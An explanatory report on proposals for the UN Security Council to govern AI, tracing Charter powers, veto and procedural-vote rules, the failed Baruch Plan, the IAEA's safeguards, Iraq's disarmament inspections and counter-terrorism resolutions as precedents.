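# Proposals for the UN Security Council to govern AI in peace and security

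## What the Security Council can and cannot do about a new technology

The United Nations (UN) Charter gives the Security Council, a body of 15 governments, primary responsibility for international peace and security. The Council can send peacekeepers, impose sanctions and authorise the use of force. Since 2023 a number of states, many of them small, have asked it to do more about artificial intelligence (AI) than hold debates. They have proposed red lines (uses of AI that every government would rule out), regular exchanges of information, coordinated responses to serious incidents, and expert bodies. Other states would rather negotiate treaties or build new institutions through the wider UN, where no country has a veto.

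The Council could act on any of these ideas only within the voting rules and powers that governments agreed in 1945, with armies and blockades in mind.

### Members, votes and the chair

China, France, Russia, the UK and the US sit on the Council permanently. The General Assembly, which includes every UN member, elects the other ten for two-year terms.

Each of the Council's 15 members has one vote. A procedural matter, such as whether to hold a meeting, passes with any nine votes, according to *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019) by Security Council Report, an independent research group. Any other decision needs nine votes and no veto, which is a vote against by a permanent member. An abstention is not a veto, so a resolution on AI could pass with ten votes while all five permanent members abstained. A resolution with 14 votes in favour would fail if the one vote against came from a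 permanent member. Sponsors drop many drafts before a vote because they expect a veto.

The Charter limits the veto by requiring a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but members have let this rule lapse. The last such abstention was in 1960, and when Russia vetoed a Chapter VI draft resolution on Ukraine in 2014, no one in the Council discussed the rule. A permanent member accused of causing an AI incident could therefore expect to vote on any inquiry into it.

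Small states have more influence over what the Council discusses. The presidency passes to a new member each month, in English alphabetical order, so an elected member presides once or twice in its term and can hold a "signature event" on a subject of its choice. South Korea chose cybersecurity in June 2024 and AI in September 2025, according to Security Council Report's *Technologies* page. Switzerland used its turn in October 2024 for a briefing on scientific developments and their effects on peace.

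Other members can still contest the meeting. Every formal meeting opens with the adoption of its agenda, and if a member objects, the Council votes. In *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000*, Sievers and Daws (2025) counted 32 procedural votes, 19 of them over the agenda. In both 2015 and 2016, nine members, the minimum needed, voted to discuss human rights in North Korea, and the meetings went ahead over China's objection. In 2018 a plan for the UN's human rights chief to brief the Council on Syria got only eight votes. He gave the briefing immediately afterwards at an Arria-formula meeting, an informal gathering that one or more members can call without a vote. Nine members can therefore put AI on the agenda even if a permanent member objects.

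### What the Charter permits

The Charter of the United Nations (1945) has no article on any particular technology. Security Council Report, in *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), describes it as technology-neutral because its main provisions concern effects rather than the means that produce them. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, similarly held in 1996 that the rules on the use of force apply "regardless of the weapons employed".

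Article 24 gives the Council a general mandate of primary responsibility for peace and security, which it exercises on behalf of all UN members and in line with the UN's purposes and principles. This is enough to justify discussing AI, and the Council has already used the mandate for terrorism, climate-related security risks and some public health emergencies.

Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, member states agree to accept and carry out the Security Council's decisions. States that want firm rules on AI look to the Council because its 15 members can bind all 193 UN members. But the article does not extend the Council's authority to new subjects, and it does not make every text the Council adopts binding.

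Article 34 allows the Council to investigate any dispute, or any situation that might lead to international friction, to determine whether it is likely to endanger peace. Security Council Report suggests that a dispute between states over who carried out a cyber operation could qualify. Damage by one country's AI system to another's power grid would fit just as well. A general inquiry into where AI is heading would be harder to justify, since the article requires a dispute or situation to investigate.

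Before the Security Council can impose coercive measures, Article 39 of the Charter requires it to determine that peace is under threat or already broken, or that a state has committed aggression. A "threat to the peace" is the broadest of these grounds, and members have extended it over the years to cover civil wars, pandemics, terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The determination is a political judgement, and the Charter's wording would allow the Council to treat a use of AI as a threat to the peace if nine members agreed and no permanent member voted against.

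Once it has made that determination, the Council can order measures short of force under Article 41. The article's open-ended list of measures includes interrupting "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". According to Security Council Report, some lawyers see the last phrase as a basis for measures against digital networks. An embargo on advanced chips for one country would be more conventional, as trade embargoes are a familiar use of the article. The Council has also legislated for all states, requiring them in resolution 1540 (2004) to adopt laws that keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups.

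Article 26 has proved the least useful provision, although it looks the most promising for military AI. It makes the Council responsible for drawing up plans for "the regulation of armaments", with help from the military chiefs of the permanent members. The Council would submit these plans to UN members only as proposals. In 1947 the Council set up a commission on conventional arms. The Soviet Union wanted immediate reductions, while the US wanted a working system of collective security first. Soviet delegates walked out in 1950, and the Council dissolved the commission in 1952. The Council has played no substantive part in regulating armaments under the article since then. Article 26 would also suit AI inside weapons better than a general-purpose model with civilian uses such as writing software and marking homework.

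Article 29 allows the Council to create whatever subsidiary organs it "deems necessary for the performance of its functions". This would be the most natural legal basis for a committee or panel on AI.

### From a meeting to a binding order

The Council's possible outputs, from the weakest in law to the strongest, are these:

| Output | What it takes | Effect on states |
|---|---|---|
| Arria-formula meeting | One member willing to convene it | None, and no Council decision |
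| Formal debate or briefing | No objection, or nine votes | None, though speeches enter the official record |
| Presidential statement | Agreement of all 15 members | Political weight, no new legal duty |
| Recommendation in a resolution | Nine votes and no veto | States may decline to follow it |
| Subsidiary organ | Nine votes; members dispute whether the veto applies | Depends on the powers in its founding resolution |
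| Binding decision | Nine votes and no veto | All UN members must comply |

A presidential statement has less legal force than a resolution, but any member, including an elected one, can block it by withholding agreement. An elected member cannot stop a resolution alone. States that settle for a statement on AI because a resolution seems too ambitious may therefore find the statement harder to get.

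According to the *Handbook*, a passage in a resolution is binding if the Council "decides" something and a recommendation if it "calls upon" states to act, and one resolution can contain both. The International Court of Justice said in 1971, in a case about South Africa's presence in Namibia, that a reader must also weigh the debates behind a resolution and the Charter articles it invokes. So a resolution that called upon states to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions would probably create no duty, even if all 15 Council members voted for it.

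### Binding, standing and intergovernmental

These three words describe separate properties: whether states must obey, whether the body has an end date, and whether governments themselves negotiate and decide. A body can have any one of these properties without the other two, but proposals for AI often group them together.

UN bodies differ in whether they can bind states, who sits on them, and how long they last. The Security Council created the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda in 1994 under Chapter VII, and states had to comply with its orders. Its judges sat as individuals, and it closed in 2015 when its work was done. The International Law Commission, which the General Assembly founded in 1947, is a standing body of lawyers who serve in a personal capacity. Governments are free to ignore its drafts. The General Assembly's working group on the security of information and communications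 technologies was intergovernmental and open to all UN members. It ran for a fixed term, from 2021 to 2025, and its reports were not binding.

The Security Council itself has all three properties, which may be one reason people confuse them when they ask it to act. Which properties an AI body needs depends on its job. Early warning requires a standing body that includes scientists, but it doesn't require the power to command. A prohibition needs legal force, which even a permanent panel of scientists cannot supply.

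### Could nine members create an AI study body?

Suppose ten members want a Council body to study AI, four abstain, and one permanent member votes against. The proposal passes if creating the body is a procedural matter, but fails if it is a substantive one. The dispute is then over who decides whether the matter is procedural.

In a joint statement at the San Francisco conference on 7 June 1945, the UK, the US, the Soviet Union and China set out which Security Council decisions would be subject to the veto. France later associated itself with the statement. The four countries classed the Council's creation of "such bodies or agencies as it may deem necessary" as procedural, and so exempt from the veto. Decisions to investigate would be subject to the veto, because an investigation could start a "chain of events" that ended in enforcement. If members disagreed about whether a proposal was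 procedural, all the permanent members would have to agree before the Council could treat it as procedural.

This last rule allows a double veto. A permanent member first votes against calling a proposal procedural, which makes it substantive, and then votes against the proposal itself. In May 1948, eight members held that creating a sub-committee on Czechoslovakia was a procedural matter, but two disagreed, including one permanent member. The Council's president therefore ruled that it was substantive.

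Eleven years later another Council president did the opposite. Laos had appealed to the UN for help, alleging aggression, and on 7 September 1959 France, the UK and the US proposed a sub-committee to examine the statements made to the Council, receive documents and "conduct such inquiries as it may determine necessary". The US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode lists the proposed members as Argentina, Italy, Japan and Tunisia. According to Time's *Asia Soothing Syrup*, the American ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, had told his staff months earlier to search the Council's proceedings for a model of a veto-proof resolution.

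The argument that followed takes up most of the verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *848th Meeting* (1959). Arkady Sobolev, the Soviet delegate, cited the 1945 statement and argued that a body free to make inquiries would in effect be conducting an investigation. The British delegate replied that the Council was merely forming a sub-committee of itself. Sobolev asked for a vote on whether the matter was procedural. The Council then had 11 members and needed seven votes. Ten voted yes and the Soviet Union voted no.

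Under the 1948 reading, that single no vote should have settled the question in Sobolev's favour. But the president, Egidio Ortona of Italy, ruled that the proposal fell under Article 29. He reasoned that whatever the article covers is procedural, because it appears under the heading "Procedure" in the Charter. He also stressed that the sub-committee would collect facts and should not investigate or make recommendations. The Council then adopted the resolution, again by ten votes to one, and Sobolev declared it "non-existent, illegal and hence not binding upon anyone".

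*Article 27*, the study of voting in the UN's own digest of Charter practice, lists both votes among those that showed a matter to be procedural. It also identifies fact-finding organs as a category in which members disputed what majority was required, and notes that nobody asked for a vote on Ortona's ruling.

In 1949 the General Assembly recommended that the Council treat the creation of subsidiary organs as procedural, but the Council did not act on this. Sievers and Daws (2015), in *Is the process for recommending an SG a "procedural" or a "substantive" question?*, list the matters that members came to accept as procedural, and subsidiary organs are not among them. They write that Council practice does not allow a president to settle a challenge by ruling, and that a permanent member need not give convincing reasons for calling a matter substantive. But they think the 1959 case leaves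 "a window of uncertainty" over whether the double veto still holds.

A vote of ten to one could therefore either create the imagined AI body or fail to create it. Its sponsors would want a sympathetic Council president in the month of the vote. They would do best to staff the body with Council members and confine it to gathering information. A panel of outside scientists would be easier to attack, because sponsors could no longer argue that the Council was only organising its own work. In 1946 the US proposed a commission of three individuals to look into incidents on Greece's borders. The proposal won eight votes, but a permanent member vetoed it.

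So nine members could try, with a respectable legal argument that rests heavily on a precedent the losing side never accepted. Winning might achieve little, since the objector could refuse all cooperation. If the objector were the US or China, the body would have to study the most capable AI systems without help from a country that builds them. An informal expert group would be easier for members who want expert discussion. One already exists on climate, and Security Council Report has recommended one for technology.

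### How the General Assembly differs

Each of the 193 UN members has one vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. Important questions need a two-thirds majority of those voting, and other questions need a simple majority. The Assembly can set up an AI panel or start treaty negotiations even if every permanent member of the Council objects. But it cannot order states to do anything about AI. Its resolutions on such matters are recommendations, and a treaty it sponsors binds only the states that join. While the Council is dealing with a particular dispute, the Assembly is not supposed to make recommendations on that dispute unless the Council asks.

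When the Security Council is deadlocked, it can refer the question to the General Assembly. In September 1960, after failing to adopt a resolution on the Congo, the Council voted eight to two to call an emergency session of the Assembly. A permanent member cast one of the two opposing votes and objected that the decision required its consent. The Council treated the vote as procedural, so the member's opposition did not block the decision.

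## Atomic energy, 1946–1968: the first technology body to answer to the Council

The UN first tried to govern a new technology five months after the bombing of Hiroshima. On 24 January 1946, 47 of its 51 members voted for its first resolution, and none voted against. The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised* (1946), created an Atomic Energy Commission. The foreign ministers of the US, the Soviet Union and the UK had agreed on the idea in Moscow a month earlier.

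### A commission with two masters

The Commission had one representative from each of the Council's then 11 members, plus one from Canada when it was not on the Council. The General Assembly asked it for proposals on exchanging basic science, keeping atomic energy peaceful, eliminating atomic weapons, and protecting states that complied from states that cheated.

The Assembly created the Commission but told it to report to the Security Council. On matters affecting security, the Council would issue directions to the Commission and hold it accountable. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) says the Soviet Union had insisted on this link because it expected the Assembly to favour the US even more than the Council did. No member had a veto in the Commission, so a majority could outvote the Soviet Union there. But the Commission could only make recommendations,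 and the Soviet Union could veto them in the Council.

The resolution also called for the work to proceed in separate stages, each building enough confidence for the next, but it did not specify their order.

### What Baruch proposed

The American plan grew out of the US State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal produced with much help from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Bertrand Goldschmidt, who was scientific adviser to the French delegation, summarizes the committee's reasoning in *A forerunner of the NPT?* (the NPT is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968). Even if every country banned the bomb and let inspectors in, a government with its own atomic plant could use it to make weapons, so the committee concluded that no government should own one.

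Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had put in charge of the negotiation, presented a revised version to the Commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), implies roughly this order of events:

1. Governments sign a treaty creating an International Atomic Development Authority, whose charter fixes the later stages.
2. The Authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and brings supplies under its control.
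3. It owns or manages every plant that can make bomb material in dangerous quantities, and it alone may research atomic explosives. It licenses and inspects safer work, such as research reactors.
4. The treaty sets penalties for offences such as seizing one of the Authority's plants, and no state can use a veto to escape them.
5. Once controls and penalties are working, the US stops making bombs, disposes of those it has and hands over its remaining know-how.

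International ownership was meant to make inspection easier. If the Authority alone could lawfully run dangerous plants, inspectors could establish a violation by finding one in a government's hands, without having to guess what the government intended to do with it.

Baruch added the clause on the veto himself. He argued that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, so there would be no time for a long debate about punishment.

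The order of the steps favoured the US. It would have learned from the survey where Soviet uranium lay before giving up anything comparable, and could then have walked away. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made a similar complaint at the time. He wrote that the Soviet Union held only two cards, its uranium reserves and the state of its research, and that the US wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

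### The Soviet replies

Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and destroy existing stocks within three months. Each government would then punish breaches under its own law. Only the US had any stocks to destroy. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled home that Gromyko also wanted two committees, one on exchanging scientific information and one on preventing harmful uses, including methods of control and sanctions. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, by the end of July he had told a closed meeting that the Council could punish violators, but that the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection.

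The Soviet position then changed. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, warned Stalin on 7 November that the Americans were attacking Soviet proposals because they left out international control. Two days later Stalin approved a call for permanent control, with special inspection bodies, within the Security Council system.

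Baruch pressed for a vote on 30 December 1946, and the Commission approved a report based on his plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to the Australian Delegation, Gromyko objected that the report did not put the control system under the Council, that its passages on the veto amounted to rewriting the Charter, and that prohibition should have come first. The abstentions could not stop the report in the Commission, but they made a veto in the Council likely.

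In June 1947 Gromyko presented a fuller plan. Governments would keep their own mines and plants, and an International Control Commission under the Security Council would inspect them. The new commission would have the same member states as the Atomic Energy Commission and its own international staff. Inspectors could enter any facility, weigh and analyse material, demand explanations, and open a special investigation if they suspected a violation. They could recommend action against a violator, but the Council would decide whether to act, and its permanent members would keep their veto.

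Goldschmidt wrote to colleagues in Paris the next day that the chances of agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. The majority discussed the plan at only a few meetings before rejecting it by nine votes to two on 5 April 1948. Goldschmidt helped write the experts' case against it. The experts objected that periodic inspection would not stop a government from diverting material, would miss secret plants and would provide no prompt enforcement.

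### A veto that everyone expected

The UN Atomic Energy Commission declared an impasse in May 1948 in its *Third Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1948). The US then took the majority plan to the Council, expecting to lose. The US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the United States Representative* (1948) instructed the delegation to finish before July, because Ukraine, then a Soviet republic with its own UN seat, would preside over the Council that month and the Soviet Union would preside in August. The delegation was to use the debate to advertise the majority plan and expose the weakness of the Soviet one. If the Soviet Union used its veto, a friendly member would propose sending the reports to the General Assembly, and the US would argue that this was procedural.

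In the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Meeting* (1948), Ukraine's delegate, Dmitry Manuilsky, accuses the Americans of replacing control over people's actions with control over things. He compares them to butchers who, when Chicago decides to stop the slaughter of cattle, reply that the city must first control the ore that goes into their knives. The vote, on 22 June, went almost exactly as planned. Nine members voted for the American resolution, the Soviet Union and Ukraine voted against it, and the Soviet veto defeated it.

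Canada then proposed sending the reports to the Assembly. Gromyko denied that the proposal was procedural. His objection could have led to a double veto like the one over Czechoslovakia a month earlier, but he and Manuilsky abstained, and the proposal passed by nine votes to none.

The Assembly asked the Commission to keep trying. According to the US State Department, the Commission's working committee voted seven to two in 1949, with two abstentions, that further discussion would serve no useful purpose. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that August. A resolution reprinted in the United Nations' *Political and Security Questions* dissolved the Commission in January 1952 and passed its work to a new Disarmament Commission, also under the Security Council.

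### Which disagreement was decisive?

Baruch fought hardest to abolish the veto, although it was probably the least important issue. If a great power broke the treaty, the only serious sanction would be war, and the other parties could threaten war with or without the Council's approval. Wallace said so publicly in September 1946, and Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto was strategically irrelevant. The quarrel still did damage, because the Soviet Union had joined the UN on condition that it had a veto, and Baruch had promoted abolition so heavily at home that he had little room to compromise.

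Inspection was a more serious obstacle, but the disagreement narrowed. The Soviet draft convention of June 1946 did not provide for international inspection. A year later the Soviet Union offered to open its declared plants and its uranium mines to inspectors. Goldschmidt came to think this offer went further than the inspections under the 1968 treaty, which exclude mines. But Moscow still rejected continuous supervision, and the majority still doubted that visiting inspectors would find a hidden plant.

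Neither side would give way on the order of the steps. Even in 1947 the Soviet Union insisted that the ban on weapons be in force before governments concluded the agreement on inspection. The US wanted international control established across the world, and above all in the Soviet Union, before it gave up its bombs. Goldschmidt calls this the "fundamental stumbling block". Both positions made military sense. The US was relying on the bomb to offset the large Soviet army in Europe. Inspections would have revealed the locations of Soviet factories, which the Soviet Union kept secret to protect them from American bombers.

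Even a better timetable might not have produced a treaty. In late 1948 the Soviet Union offered to bring prohibition and control into force simultaneously, but the talks did not recover. In August 1945 Stalin had begun a crash programme to build the bomb, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe, who call the failure "overdetermined", write that by mid-1946 the US government had also lost hope and was negotiating largely for propaganda. The delegates could not merge the two plans because they disagreed about sequence, but the distrust behind that disagreement would have threatened any plan.

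### An agency outside the Council

The American proposal that eventually led to an agency came in December 1953, when President Eisenhower suggested to the General Assembly that the nuclear powers give some of their bomb material to a new agency, which would put it to peaceful use in other countries. It did not require any country to disarm, so it avoided the question of who would disarm first.

The US drafted a statute with seven friendly governments, then brought in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil for talks in Washington in 1956. A conference of 81 states at UN headquarters approved the text that October, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957. The agency was created by its own treaty, so it didn't need a Council vote that a permanent member could veto. India's delegate, Homi Bhabha, complained at the conference that inspection would fall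 on poorer countries that accepted help, while countries with their own nuclear industries would escape it.

The Statute links the Agency to the Council without putting the Council in charge. The Agency reports every year to the General Assembly, and it must notify the Council of any question within the Council's competence. A Board of Governors, originally 23 states, runs the Agency between its annual conferences. The Board takes most decisions by simple majority, and no member has a veto.

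Its inspections, known as safeguards, at first covered only particular plants and materials, often ones that a country had imported. The 1968 treaty extended them to all the nuclear material used for peaceful purposes in each non-nuclear state that joined. The standard agreement for those states sets up a repeating cycle. A government first declares its nuclear material and describes the design of its plants. Operators keep a ledger of everything that enters and leaves, and the government reports the changes to the Agency. Inspectors then visit to compare the ledger with the reports, weigh items, take samples, and check seals and cameras. At the end of each accounting period the Agency works out a balance:

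*material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock*

The result is rarely zero, because measurements are imperfect and some material sticks in pipes. A gap too large for these causes to explain calls for an investigation. The Agency's benchmark for plutonium is eight kilograms, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that a country could make a bomb.

Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to correct it, and the Statute requires the Board to report the case to the Security Council, the General Assembly and all members of the Agency. If the state still does not comply, the Agency can cut off assistance, ask for its materials back and suspend the state's membership rights. Under the standard agreement, the Board may also go to the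 Council when the Agency cannot verify that no nuclear material is missing.

Any permanent member can still veto Council action to punish a violation, but none can prevent the Board from reporting one. Baruch had wanted to remove the veto from the whole process, whereas the IAEA's founders kept it out of detection but left it in place for enforcement. They also let governments own their plants, subject to visits by inspectors, much as Gromyko had proposed in 1947. Goldschmidt found it curious that the Soviets never pointed out the similarity.

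### The bargain of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, defines nuclear-weapon states as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the US, the Soviet Union, the UK, France and China. These states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone. All other members promise not to make or acquire them, and accept IAEA safeguards. In return, non-nuclear states keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and every member undertakes to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. The treaty sets no date for disarmament and assigns nobody to inspect it.

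The 1948 experts would have rejected this treaty, because they thought it "completely unrealistic to expect any nation to renounce atomic weapons" without assurance that all nations would be prevented from producing them. Goldschmidt notes, with some embarrassment, that 127 non-nuclear states had joined by February 1986.

Those states wanted to know who would defend them, and the Council responded with resolution 255 on 19 June 1968. It recognised that the Council, and "above all its nuclear-weapon State permanent members", would have to act immediately if a non-nuclear state faced nuclear aggression or the threat of it. The Council also welcomed statements by the US, the Soviet Union and the UK that they would provide or support immediate assistance to a victim that had joined the treaty. Ten members voted in favour, and Algeria, Brazil, France, India and Pakistan abstained.

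The resolution gave non-nuclear states little protection in exchange for their promise not to build a bomb. It was a political assurance from governments that kept their own bombs, and it created no new duty. A permanent member that launched or backed an attack could veto the Council's response. The People's Republic of China, which had tested a bomb in 1964, was not in the UN, because the government in Taipei held China's seat until 1971.

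### How far the comparison with AI goes

Calls for an "IAEA for AI", which began reaching the Council in 2023, are modeled on a system that depends on a physical material. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946) starts its technical findings from the fact that uranium and thorium have a unique role in atomic energy. An inspector who controls those metals controls the whole field. The closest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip, which inspectors could count. But counting chips would not show what they are computing, and someone can copy a trained model without anything going missing from an inventory.

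In 1946 the only nuclear plants of industrial size were in the US. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe thought that AI was much more widely spread and had lower barriers to entry. That contrast is weaker today for training frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, because the training requires very large data centres. It still holds for running a model once its developer has released it.

Governments paid for and controlled early nuclear technology, while private companies build most AI. A government that signed an AI treaty would therefore have to impose its terms on companies that had not taken part in the negotiation. This difficulty is not new, since IAEA inspectors already visit power plants that private firms own.

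Zaidi and Dafoe see two further differences that would make an AI treaty harder to reach. After Hiroshima, everyone knew what the bomb did, whereas the dangers of AI may remain theoretical until after governments have had their chance to act. Also, once a country's nuclear arsenal can survive a first strike and hit back, building it up further gains the country little, so it can decide that it has enough, but they see no such point for AI.

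The political problems of controlling atomic energy apply to AI more than the technical ones do. A country that leads in AI would want proof that its rivals had accepted controls before it slowed down, while the rivals would fear that inspections would expose their secrets and make the leader's advantage permanent. Manuilsky's argument about the butchers also has a modern form. Some governments want to prohibit certain uses of AI, and others would rather control the chips and data centres that make those uses possible. In 1948 the majority answered that a prohibition is worth little without a way to detect breaches.

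People who apply this history to AI disagree about its lesson. *Cold War to Code War*, from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, takes the failure as evidence that governments resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit, and looks for ways to make the sacrifice easier. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests instead that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly. The record favours the second reading, because governments accepted IAEA inspection after refusing international ownership. But they accepted it late. By 1959, two years after the IAEA was founded, the US and the Soviet Union had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons between them, up from fewer than 20 in 1947.

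## The Council as lawmaker and inspector, 1991–2026

IAEA inspectors could look only where a government had agreed to let them. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it declared at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They did not discover that Iraqi scientists were secretly learning to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly at the same site. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Council sent in inspectors with much wider powers. In 2001 it began to write rules for every country without waiting for a treaty, first on terrorism and then, in 2004, on weapons of mass destruction.

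### Disarming Iraq

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition drove its army out in February 1991. On 3 April the Council set the terms of the ceasefire in resolution 687. Twelve members voted for it, Cuba voted against, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, and any material it could use in a nuclear weapon. Iraq accepted the terms three days later.

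The IAEA took on the nuclear work, and the Council created a subsidiary organ, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), for everything else. Iraq had 15 days to declare what it had and where it was kept. UNSCOM could inspect the declared sites and any others it chose, supervise the destruction of what it found, and then monitor factories and laboratories to make sure Iraq did not start again. When Iraq hid equipment that summer, the Council demanded "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to any site, record or vehicle, and authorised flights over the whole country. The US lent UNSCOM a U-2 spy plane. Iraq had to pay for all of this, and other countries could not freely buy its oil until the Council agreed that it had disarmed.

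Inspectors needed these powers because Iraq obstructed their work. In June 1991 a team near Falluja photographed lorries driving away with calutrons, large magnetic machines for enriching uranium, while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. In September Iraqi guards held 44 inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors refused to hand back documents on bomb design.

By 1998 UNSCOM had accounted for the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent. Germ weapons took longest to account for. Until July 1995 Iraq denied having had any offensive programme. By then UNSCOM had learned from foreign suppliers that Iraq had bought far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq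 then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin. UNSCOM demolished the main germ weapons plant in 1996.

Iraq had just lost a war, could not sell its oil freely, and had foreign warplanes patrolling much of its airspace, yet it still obstructed the inspectors for years.

The inspectors also relied on Council members wanting the same outcome, but by the mid-1990s the members disagreed. China, France and Russia wanted Iraq to see a way out of the embargo. In March 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the idea that the embargo should end once Iraq had met its disarmament obligations. Ending it required the Council's agreement, so the US could use its veto to keep the embargo in place whatever UNSCOM reported. This "reverse veto", as lawyers call it, took away much of Iraq's reason to cooperate.

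In December 1998 UNSCOM reported that Iraq was again obstructing its inspections. The inspectors left, the US and the UK bombed Iraq, and no UN weapons inspectors returned for almost four years. Newspapers then reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership. Governments had lent UNSCOM most of its experts and paid their salaries, so the charge was easy to believe. The Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with a new commission, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees. China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained from the vote.

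The Council united again in November 2002, when all 15 members voted for resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply. Iraq let UNMOVIC's inspectors in as American troops gathered in the region. In less than four months the inspectors made 731 visits to 411 sites. They destroyed about 70 missiles that exceeded the permitted range, and found no evidence that Iraq had restarted its chemical, biological or nuclear programmes. The US and the UK invaded anyway in March 2003, without a further resolution. The American-led team that searched the country afterwards broadly confirmed the inspectors' findings, and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks in 1991.

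Iraq is the best evidence that intrusive inspection can work, but it is a poor model for inspecting powerful states. A permanent member would veto any resolution that treated it as the Council treated Iraq, and would probably protect a close ally too. The Council therefore could not impose coercive inspections on the US or China, where companies build most of the leading frontier AI systems.

### Resolution 1373: duties for every state

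On 28 September 2001, 17 days after al-Qaida's attacks on the US, the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1373 in a meeting that lasted about five minutes. Earlier binding decisions had nearly always concerned a particular country or conflict. This one declared any act of international terrorism a threat to the peace and required every government to include certain provisions in its laws.

States must make it a crime to finance terrorism and must freeze terrorists' assets without delay. They must also deny terrorists safe haven, bring them to justice, and control borders and travel documents. Much of the section on money came from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing that only four states had joined at the time, so the Council in effect imposed parts of that treaty on everyone else. But it left out the treaty's description of a terrorist act and gave no other definition, so governments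 have decided for themselves whom the rules cover. Some have used them against political opponents.

The Council also set up a Counter-Terrorism Committee of all 15 Council members and gave states 90 days to report to it. Every UN member had filed a first report by 2003. In 2004 the Council added a staff of experts, the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate, to visit countries and recommend improvements. The experts need the host's consent to visit, and the Committee cannot punish a state that ignores their advice. UN officials tend to praise how quickly the Council acted. Vladimir Voronkov, the head of the UN's counter-terrorism office, says in a record of briefings published by the UN Security Council (2021) that one can "hardly overstate the importance of the Council's rapid action".

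Later resolutions added to these duties. In resolution 2396 (2017), the Council decided that all states "shall develop and implement systems to collect biometric data" to identify terrorists, and it listed facial recognition as one possible kind. The Council has thus already legislated on a technology that now relies on AI, though it did so to make governments use it.

### The 2026 statement on terrorists' use of technology

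On terrorists' use of new technology, members have mostly settled for non-binding texts. The Counter-Terrorism Committee met in India in October 2022 and adopted the Delhi Declaration on the subject. That December, under India's presidency, the Council welcomed the declaration in a presidential statement, ThePrint reported.

Even these statements are hard to negotiate. Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2025) follows one from first draft to adoption. Algeria circulated a text on 11 January 2025, held two rounds of talks, and on 22 January put a revised version "under silence", meaning it would be accepted unless a member objected before a deadline. Russia objected the next day, apparently over a passage on paying for African peace operations. Algeria tried again without the passage, and the Council adopted the statement on 24 January.

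By then, Denmark, Slovenia and the UK had failed to add wording on women and gender, which Russia and others opposed. Russia had wanted to replace "violent extremism" with "extremism", but other members refused, and the final text uses neither term. It kept a call on states to "summon the requisite political will to denounce all acts of terrorism" (United Nations, 2025).

The Council adopted its next presidential statement on terrorism on 11 September 2026, at a meeting France called for the 25th anniversary of the 2001 attacks. According to Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026), members were deeply concerned about terrorists' growing use of new technologies, particularly the internet. They were also worried about terrorists using drones to attack critical infrastructure and public places and to smuggle drugs and arms. They recognised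 that innovation may also help counter-terrorism, and urged states to cooperate.

Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), a UN News report, mentions "reportedly tense talks" over naming specific groups in the statement and over new language on technology, but it does not identify the governments on either side. It also calls the statement the Council's first on terrorism in five years, although the Council had issued others in 2022 and 2025.

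It is also unclear whether the members agreed to mention AI, which Xinhua's summary leaves out. An Indian news agency's report, Prokerala's *UNSC calls for new strategies to counter terrorists using AI, drones*, quotes a unanimous "press statement" from the same day that lists artificial intelligence among the technologies the Council must find a way to counter. Press statements rank below presidential statements. If both accounts are accurate and Xinhua omitted nothing important, members accepted the words "artificial intelligence" only in the less formal text. But the quoted passage describes the Council from the outside, and it reads more like an account of the meeting than a text that 15 governments negotiated.

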